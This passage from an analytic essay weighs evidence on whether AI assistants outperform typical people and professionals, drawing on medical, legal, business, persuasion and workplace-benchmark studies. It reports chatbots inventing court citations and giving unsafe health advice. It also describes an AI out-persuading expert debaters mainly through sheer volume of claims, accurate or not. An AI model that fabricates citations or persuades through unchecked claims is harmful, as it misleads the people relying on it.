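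Rough parity with the clinicians is a good result for AMIE, which had only a typed conversation, while they could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript. But the final diagnoses used to score both sides weren't independent of either. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, which AMIE's suggestions may have influenced.

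The physicians watching never had to stop a chat, though with only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. They interjected three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether talking to it left anyone better off.

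### The Oxford trial

AMIE leads the conversation, as a doctor does, but most people who consult ChatGPT about a symptom lead it themselves and then have to decide what to do with the reply. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested the second situation with 1,298 UK adults.

Each participant read a short scenario written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

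| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | About the same as people using the models |

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial's figures on naming conditions as evidence that good answers to neatly posed questions don't show that a model can deal safely with the public. People with an assistant did worse at naming conditions than people without one, and no better at choosing care. The models alone named a relevant condition twice as often as the control group. The trial therefore supports the claim that assistants know more medicine than typical people, but undermines the claim that they help typical people.

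#### Where the conversations broke down

The transcripts show that people often left out facts that mattered. In about half of a sample of 30 conversations, the opening message described the problem incompletely. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations, compared with 95% when given the full text.

The rest of the loss came after the model had replied. If it mentioned a relevant condition in at least 66% of conversations and at most 34.5% of users named one, then at most about half of the good suggestions appeared in the users' answers (34.5 ÷ 66 = 0.52). The models usually offered more than one possibility, and an untrained reader has little basis for choosing among them. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, and the model advised one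 to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The participants were imagining an illness. Someone who was really ill might read more carefully, or be in too much pain to read to the end. The three models date from 2024, and none reasoned at length before answering. Nobody seems to have repeated the full trial with models from 2026.

Hua and colleagues ran the closest comparable test in July 2026, on a much smaller scale. They wrote four scripts in which a patient opens with a vague message and reveals the danger later, and sent them to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one script, the patient first blames food poisoning for vomiting, then reveals that they have diabetes and skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal. All three models answered the first message with home-care advice and a list of warning signs for food poisoning or dehydration,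 and none asked about long-term illness or medication. Across the four scripts, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Giving this advice first isn't always wrong. The models also corrected a dangerous plan in 8 of 9 cases once the patient had stated it, but a patient who accepted the first reply and left the chat wouldn't get that correction.

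Testing with simulated patients is much cheaper but would probably miss this. Bean's team also had a language model play the patient, and its conversations went better than people's and didn't predict where people would fail. Simulated users also differ from real ones outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong.

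### When the user is a doctor

Lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because doctors using an assistant also do worse than the assistant alone. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

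Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a gap that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, with some help from the researchers, who refined the prompt in advance and pasted in the whole case. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and eight of the 50 had never used such a model. Goh and colleagues warn that the result doesn't justify letting the model diagnose by itself, since clinicians had already gathered and summarized all the information it was given.

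The next trial kept the cases and the scoring but changed how the physicians worked. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that did its own analysis of the case and then listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. A member of the research team showed the 70 participants how to paste in the whole case.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
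| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physicians who wrote an answer, then saw the AI's | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The paper's abstract reports 90% for the AI alone, while its results section reports 87%. Neither group of physicians using the AI differed significantly from the AI alone. Physicians using the AI clearly did better than those using ordinary sources, in a trial that used a different procedure and a model from the same GPT-4 family. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of how physicians handle treatment decisions that have no single right answer, also found that GPT-4 improved physicians' scores by about six points.

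Sánchez's (2026) review of this field, *Augmentation or erosion?*, includes only one randomized trial of AI in open-ended diagnosis, by Goh and colleagues, which had a null result. Sánchez excludes the trial by Everett and colleagues because the review accepts only peer-reviewed work and theirs had been published as a preprint. Sánchez notes that nobody has directly tested the usual explanations for the null result.

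Physicians using AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in any of these trials. A hypothetical example shows why that is hard. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A physician who corrects half of its ten mistakes gains five cases, but loses that gain by wrongly overruling five of the 90 correct answers, or about 6% of them. The doctors in Wu and colleagues' study, who used GPT-5.4, also did worse than the leading models alone.

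Accepting all of the AI's answers would mean accepting its errors, and doctors make that mistake too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions with help from a model that was wrong on some of them. The invitation hadn't warned them about these errors. Their accuracy rose overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

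### Legal advice

The tenant is more like the participants in the Oxford trial than like the doctors. But nobody seems to have run a trial in which people bring a legal problem to an assistant and experts grade their decisions. The closest studies have laypeople read finished advice. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) used 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, with answers from UK lawyers and from GPT-4o. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to act on each answer. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. In a separate experiment, people could tell the model's answers from the lawyers' better than chance.

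This measures how convincing the advice was, and the participants could not check whether it was right. A tenant might prefer the assistant's letter because it is longer and clearer, but still lose her home if the letter gives the wrong notice period.

Trials with law students, who know enough to check an assistant's answers, suggest that better models do help trained users. In 2023 Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz gave 60 students legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. Schwarcz and other colleagues repeated the trial in 2025 with OpenAI's o1-preview and with Vincent AI, a legal product that searches case law before answering. Both tools improved the students' speed and the quality of their work. Students using o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but included some invented material,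 while those using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students with no AI.

### A mentor for small businesses

Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke, Solène Delecourt, David Holtz and Rembrand Koning recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could ask an AI mentor based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business training guide. The researchers tracked revenue and profits over the following months.

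On average the mentor made no difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing better than average before the trial gained about 15%, and those whose businesses had been doing worse lost about 8%. An early version of the paper attributed the split to owners of weaker businesses asking for help with harder problems. A later version found that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and attributed the split to which suggestions the owners followed and how. Owners of weaker businesses tended to take generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more.

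An assistant that knows nothing about the street outside a café may give its owner generic advice, such as lower prices, a loyalty card and longer opening hours, which are sensible for some cafés. An owner who knows that his customers are commuters in a hurry will ignore the loyalty card and open earlier. One who has never worked out why people come in may cut his prices and lose money while selling the same number of coffees. The advice could leave him worse off even if it was better than most of his friends would give.

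The researchers found the split by dividing owners after the main result came out as zero, so it needs to be tested again with newer models. GPT-4 is old now, and a current assistant might ask about the commuters. A later trial, *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), had some students in summer entrepreneurship courses rehearse business situations with simulated teammates. Those students wrote significantly better business plans than students who had ordinary AI tools. Both groups had AI, so the trial shows that the form of the help matters, though it measured only marks on a plan and not business results.

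### Persuasion against the best

Most of these trials compare an assistant with typical people or ordinary professionals, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked for the best human persuaders they could find. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person trying to raise that rating, and then rated it again. The table gives the change in points relative to participants who chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral.

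| Human persuaders | Their effect | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary adults | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 adults | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching was eight hours of practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did reliably better than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 1,000 new persuaders from any of the groups, including elite debaters, would do so.

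This is the closest any of these trials comes to the best-human bar, but the AI's advantage seems to be mostly speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied exactly with the coached debaters. A face-to-face argument would also limit anyone to the speed of speech. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than their debaters.

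The AI was also better than people at raising money. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with the AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months after the chats about opinions, the AI's effect on those opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

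People ignored half of the good suggestions in the Oxford trial, but here they evidently did take up what an AI wrote, probably partly because persuasion requires little from them. An AI can argue for a housing policy without knowing anything about the reader, but it can't diagnose a headache without facts from the patient. Persuasive skill is also a poor guide to the quality of advice. The number of claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). That makes the laypeople's preference for the model's legal advice even weaker evidence that the advice was good.

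### Whether the gap will close

Someone who thinks assistants already outperform typical people can accept the Oxford result in full. On that view, the models could give the right answer, but the users failed to get it from them. The trial then shows a problem with how people use assistants, and it isn't evidence that the assistants are less capable.

But drawing out the facts is part of an adviser's job. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient, before any examination or test. A doctor who gave excellent opinions on other doctors' notes but couldn't interview patients would not be an excellent family doctor. If advising includes the interview, the assistants in the Oxford trial were worse advisers than their 94.9% score implies, although the trial doesn't show whether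 they were worse than a typical person trying to help a friend.

Optimists reply that better models or interfaces will close the gap. Newer models clearly helped the law students. But in the Oxford trial, the models' knowledge of conditions was already close to perfect, so more knowledge could hardly have helped. A new model would have to be better at asking questions and explaining. Results from Hua and colleagues suggest that models of mid-2026 still often failed to ask questions first.

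Hua and colleagues fixed much of that without a new model by adding a short prompt that required a few questions about urgency before any advice. The number of first replies that opened with home-care advice fell from nine of 12 to none. But only one of the three models' first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illness or medication.

Much larger trials have had similar results. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker that ran on a Google Gemini model. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chat assistants do. The other four interviewed the user before suggesting possible causes, using either the standard questions doctors learn or questions the model chose. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average, measured by whether their top five causes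 included the diagnosis the user later reported getting from a clinician. Accuracy was similar with the standard questions and the model's own.

Breda and colleagues also gave transcripts of 517 of the conversations to clinicians, who wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Other clinicians, who didn't know who had written each list, ranked the AI's list best of three more than half the time. The clinicians who wrote lists couldn't ask questions of their own, which is a handicap for people trained to interview.

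This addresses only the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial. It shows that an AI can get the facts it needs from ordinary people, but not that those people then understand and follow what it tells them. Users there took up at most half of the good suggestions. If an interviewing assistant had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations and users had still taken up only half of those suggestions, about 48% of users would have named a relevant condition, compared with about 47% of the control group, which had search engines.

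Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, come closer to testing the second step. They compared a plain chatbot with a structured one that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment by gathering the facts, explaining what to expect and drawing up a list of questions. Both ran on the same Gemini model. Afterwards, 73.8% of people felt prepared with the structured version, compared with 57.0% with the plain one. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations they reviewed and 50.6% of the plain ones.

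Google researchers ran this trial and the Fitbit one on Google's own products, and neither included people without an AI. Feeling prepared may also be a poor measure of being prepared, because the patients' ratings weren't significantly correlated with the clinicians'. Tan and colleagues asked people two weeks later how their appointments had gone, but got answers for only 95 of the 866 conversations, and only 22 of those 95 were with the plain chatbot.

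## What records of everyday use show

Trials usually stop following participants soon after the conversation ends, and many participants only pretend to have the problem they ask about. Records of everyday use contain questions from people who really had a fever or an eviction letter and could be harmed by a wrong answer. They also include questions that test designers would not have thought of.

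But these records rarely show what the person would have done otherwise. Suppose the tenant asks an assistant about her letter, follows its advice and keeps her home. Her chat history can't show whether the landlord would have backed down anyway, or whether her cousin would have told her the same thing. Comparing her with tenants who never asked doesn't solve this, because people who consult an assistant may be more worried, be better organized or have less access to other help than those who don't.

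### What people ask for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages to OpenAI's assistant by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use. Two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or summarize text or to draft an argument, mostly from material the user supplied, according to a United Nations University (UNU) summary of the study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. UNU reports that about 29% of use was practical guidance, meaning personal advice such as a workout plan or help with homework. Seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of use in the year to mid-2025.

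These categories don't show what share of questions are legal. The tenant's question could count as practical guidance or seeking information, and would count as writing if she asked for a draft reply to her landlord.

The data on business advice are also thin. Among people in management and business jobs, 52% of work messages were about writing, so the café owner is probably more likely to ask for a better-worded email to a supplier than for advice on opening a second shop. If he does ask about the shop, his chat history won't include his profits. The Kenyan trial of an AI mentor could measure the effect of advice on profits only because the researchers had a control group and collected the owners' results.

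The share of use that concerns health is clearer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Health's share ranged from 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil, and about half or more of these conversations concerned the user's own health. A study they cite of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot found that about one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions and one in seven the health of someone in the user's care. People often asked outside clinic hours, when an assistant is more likely to be the best help available.

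### How safe the health answers were

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. They counted a conversation as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or lower. They then repeated the ratings for conversations where the user had earlier told ChatGPT something relevant, such as having an ulcer, this time giving Gemini that history.

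| Country | High-risk share of all health conversations | Users with a history: judge not told | Users with a history: judge told |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

Chat history mattered most for fitness advice, which looked fairly safe until the judge knew about the user's health conditions. Tests with invented patients mostly miss this, because the relevant fact may have come up weeks earlier in a different chat.

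The headline rate of about one in five is harder to interpret. Each conversation is rated by its lowest-scoring reply, so longer ones are more likely to fail. This could help explain why the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, since people may have longer conversations with better models. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest this explanation, and also that newer models may refuse less often. GPT-5.2, the newest model in their data, did better in India and Nigeria, and ChatGPT has changed since then.

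The ratings are also an AI's opinion. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific failure in each, but no clinician checked them, and nobody knows whether any user came to harm. In 56 of the 128, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how urgent the problem was. A relative who says "take some paracetamol and lie down" often does the same. Without rating advice from relatives and friends on the same scale, a one-in-five failure rate can't show whether ChatGPT is better or worse than a typical person.

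A separate test of ChatGPT Health, a dedicated health assistant, showed a similar gap. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, the assistant recommended less urgent care than necessary in 52% of emergency cases. That is alarming because people may consult it when deciding whether to call an ambulance. They might not decide better alone, though. In the Oxford trial, which used different cases, people without an assistant chose the right level of care less than half the time. The 52% figure also doesn't count cases where the assistant recommended more urgent care than necessary. An assistant that sent everyone to hospital would never underrate an emergency, but it would be useless for minor illnesses such as colds.

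### The Nairobi clinics

In medicine, the best record of everyday use comes from professionals. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In early 2025, Penda gave some clinicians AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that checks their notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a warning the clinician can ignore, and red for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

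Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to 57 clinicians who had an AI decision-support tool and 49 who didn't. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

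The published figures also imply how often clinicians made mistakes without help. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits, and that this is 16% of such errors:

error rate without the tool = (1 ÷ 18.1) ÷ 0.16 = 35%

The same calculation works for each stage of the visit.

| Stage of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
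| Taking the history and examining | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% |

Few studies measure how often trained people make mistakes on ordinary working days, and the rates here are high. Many studies instead compare a model with doctors who work through written cases without patients waiting. The rates here may be somewhat overstated, because the reviewing physicians saw only the notes and a clinician may give good advice without writing it down. For the same reason, some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

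Patients in the two groups recovered at similar rates. Eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested health outcomes directly in a randomized trial at Penda. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics (one clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI. The margin of error ran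 from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

The two studies are consistent if most errors do no lasting harm within two weeks. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits in the first study, but only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure in the second. Most coughs and fevers get better even after the wrong prescription. One adviser can therefore score much higher than another in blind grading and still make almost no difference to how many people recover, especially when few patients are seriously ill.

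In the same trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the AI and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts thought their response was unjustified in 72%. These figures don't show that GPT-4o was a better clinician, because the experts reviewed only cases in which it had raised a serious concern, so problems it missed couldn't count against it. Red alerts can also concern gaps in the notes, such as missing vital signs, which a clinician may reasonably put off fixing.

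### Invented cases in court

A chatbot's legal mistakes can end up on the public record. In 2023 a New York judge penalized two lawyers for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has collected similar rulings in a public database since 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

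Most of the people responsible were representing themselves, but many were lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October.

| American cases in the database | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,492 | 100% |
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |

The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Worldwide, more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Another database lists 295 cases of AI misuse in Australia, and people without lawyers account for 81% of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*.

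Legal training evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will check a citation. Some of the lawyers were using products sold to lawyers, not consumer chatbots. Most rulings don't identify the tool, but of the 117 cases involving American lawyers that do, roughly 30 to 40 name such a product and about half name ChatGPT or another GPT model.

The total number of cases per quarter is falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, but the quarter was little more than half over and judges rule some time after a filing. He attributes the decline mostly to better models. Judges may also be getting tired of writing about the problem, which would lower the count even if the filings hadn't changed.

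Mistakes that are harder to spot may not be becoming less common. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were false quotations. A search can show that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. Hicks also cites tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. Briefs with these errors look like ordinary legal writing, so the errors are much less likely to end up in a database.

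### From a count to a percentile

Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered". Whether he is right depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, and nobody knows that number. If people worldwide submitted 100,000 such filings in the third quarter of 2026, the 376 cases would be about one in 270, and if they submitted 10 million, about one in 27,000. His database also covers only mistakes that a court noticed and discussed, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

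Some evidence suggests that AI helps write a large number of court filings. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. Signs of AI use aren't proof, and two counties near Silicon Valley may not be typical. But if use is anywhere near that level elsewhere, either AI invents citations in only a small share of the filings it helps write, or courts miss most of the invented citations.

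Even an exact error rate for AI would not give its percentile among people, because that also requires error rates for people working without AI. Charlotin's database excludes their errors by design. It isn't always clear whether an error came from AI. In 2024, a Spanish lawyer cited 19 nonexistent rulings of the country's Constitutional Court and blamed a database. The court reprimanded him without deciding whether AI was responsible, because checking the citations was his job either way.

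Invented citations would also be a poor basis for ranking the tenant's assistant against typical people, because counts of visible errors favour advisers who say little. An untrained adult writing to a court without help would probably cite no cases, and so would invent none. She would score better than every AI system that occasionally makes one up, even if her letter missed the argument that could save her home.

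Results in court would be a better measure. Hindustan Times describes two unpublished American studies that found large increases in filings by people using AI to represent themselves. These people seldom won, and their win rate did not appear to change. Suppose the number filing each year rose from 1,000 to 1,600 and 5% still won. That would make 30 more winners and 570 more losers, some of whom may have to pay the other side's costs. The steady win rate could mean that AI didn't help, or that it helped people with weaker cases do as well as those who would have filed anyway. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* quotes a judge in Washington state who used to see one or two motions from a person without a lawyer and now may get "10 motions in 20 minutes". In one document that she attributes to a chatbot, the law was accurate but none of it was relevant.

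The Penda study came closer to providing the data needed for a percentile, because physicians rated a random sample of visits, not just those that went wrong. They rated 5,666 visits by 106 clinicians, an average of about 53 per clinician. That is enough to roughly estimate a clinician's error rate, though one whose true rate was 35% could easily score anywhere from 22% to 48%. Researchers could place an AI on that scale by having it diagnose and treat the same patients by itself. AI Consult only commented on clinicians' notes, so the study measured how much it helped them, not how it would rank among them.

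## Work that does not fit in a conversation

An assistant that ranked above every clinician at Penda on written cases would still do only part of a clinician's job. The same goes for housing law. Suppose the tenant's landlord takes her to court and she finds a solicitor. Over the next four months, the solicitor gathers the tenancy agreement, bank statements and photographs of the broken boiler, learns the local court's requirements for papers, and corrects a wrong payment date in her own draft. She also chases the council for an inspection report and negotiates with the landlord's solicitor. A short chat leaves out nearly all of this sustained work, including learning on the job, using files and software, checking one's own results and dealing with several people.

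Most definitions of AGI, including Legg's and the Forecasting Research Institute's, cover work that does not fit in a conversation. Anyone who infers AGI from good chat answers therefore has to show that success in chat carries over to such work.

### Whole freelance projects

The broadest evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one project in which a client wanted a 3D model and lifelike pictures of an engagement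 ring with a different stone. In another, the client sent only a voice recording and wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

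| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led the November ranking, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%), GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), Claude Fable 5.1 (17.9%) and Gemini 4 Argon (17.1%). With 240 projects, chance alone could move each score by five or six points, so Fable 5.2's lead is real but the order of the next four isn't reliable.

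Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better conditions. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project. By July the default was $50, and Fable 5 had $150, which is three-quarters of what the median client paid the freelancer. The newer systems could also work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs.

The human level on this test is below 100%. A second freelancer of equal skill would presumably fall short of the first one's work on many projects, though nobody seems to have measured how many. The projects come from 23 fields, and the person who drew the ring probably couldn't animate the advertisement. A typical adult would complete very few of them to a professional standard. So Fable 5.2 almost certainly does better on this test than the typical adult, and probably better than any single person, but it still does worse than the specialist on most projects.

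The index also excludes remote projects that involve direct contact with clients, such as tutoring, and those whose results take a long time to judge.

### Work that lasts for days

METR measures task length by paying professionals to do tasks and recording how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A 16-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take professionals about 16 hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

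In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One likely reason is that, according to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

The people who set the times are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, so METR is comparing AI with people far more capable than a typical adult. But they don't know the projects beforehand. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by factors of ten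 or more. A program can also score each task. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its professionals lacked the background that someone in the job would have. That makes models look better. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points to a bias in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Suppose ten engineers try a task, eight give up and two finish in ten hours. METR would count it as a ten-hour task, although most of the engineers couldn't do it. A model that succeeds half the time would beat most of them.

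A 50% success rate is also not much use to the tenant, who needs someone who will reliably file the right papers. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

### Learning on the job

ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to test the start of learning. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between requests.

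The standard set-up is fairer for ranking models against each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people, since a person who has worked out what a lever does still knows it on the next move. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical tester on 96% of the levels, which is good evidence that it can work out a small, unfamiliar system faster than a typical person.

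A new employee also has to remember things for months after she learns them. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories, which includes taking a correction and applying it later without a reminder. For example, a colleague tells a trainee solicitor once how the court wants its bundles numbered, and she numbers them that way from then on.

Developers have been working on this problem since GPT-5. In long sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, earlier models had to keep summarizing the history of their work, and a summary could omit why an attempted repair had failed. OpenAI says Astra can keep notes and search the earlier history. Notes and a searchable history may be enough for a housing case, where most of what matters is written down, but less so for skills that improve with practice.

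### Files and software

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer, for instance by clicking through programs and filling in forms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives OpenAI's figure for Claude Opus 5 as 70.2%. These figures don't show how any of the models ranks among people.

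The scores also appear to include partial credit, in which case 72.6% is not the share of tasks that Astra finished. A model that did 70% of every task would score 70%, and so would one that finished seven tasks in ten and made no progress on the rest. An employer could hand some tasks over to the second model but would have to finish every task given to the first.

Models do much worse when a task requires finding the relevant facts in a large pile of files and gives no credit unless the work is right. GDPx gives models a simulated workplace and, by default, eight hours. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million and the model must work through about 2,000 files. When the test came out in early November, nearly every model scored 0% in both finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan,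 Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the overall lead by the end of the month. Without scores for human associates under the same time limit, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the models and how much to the difficulty of the tasks.

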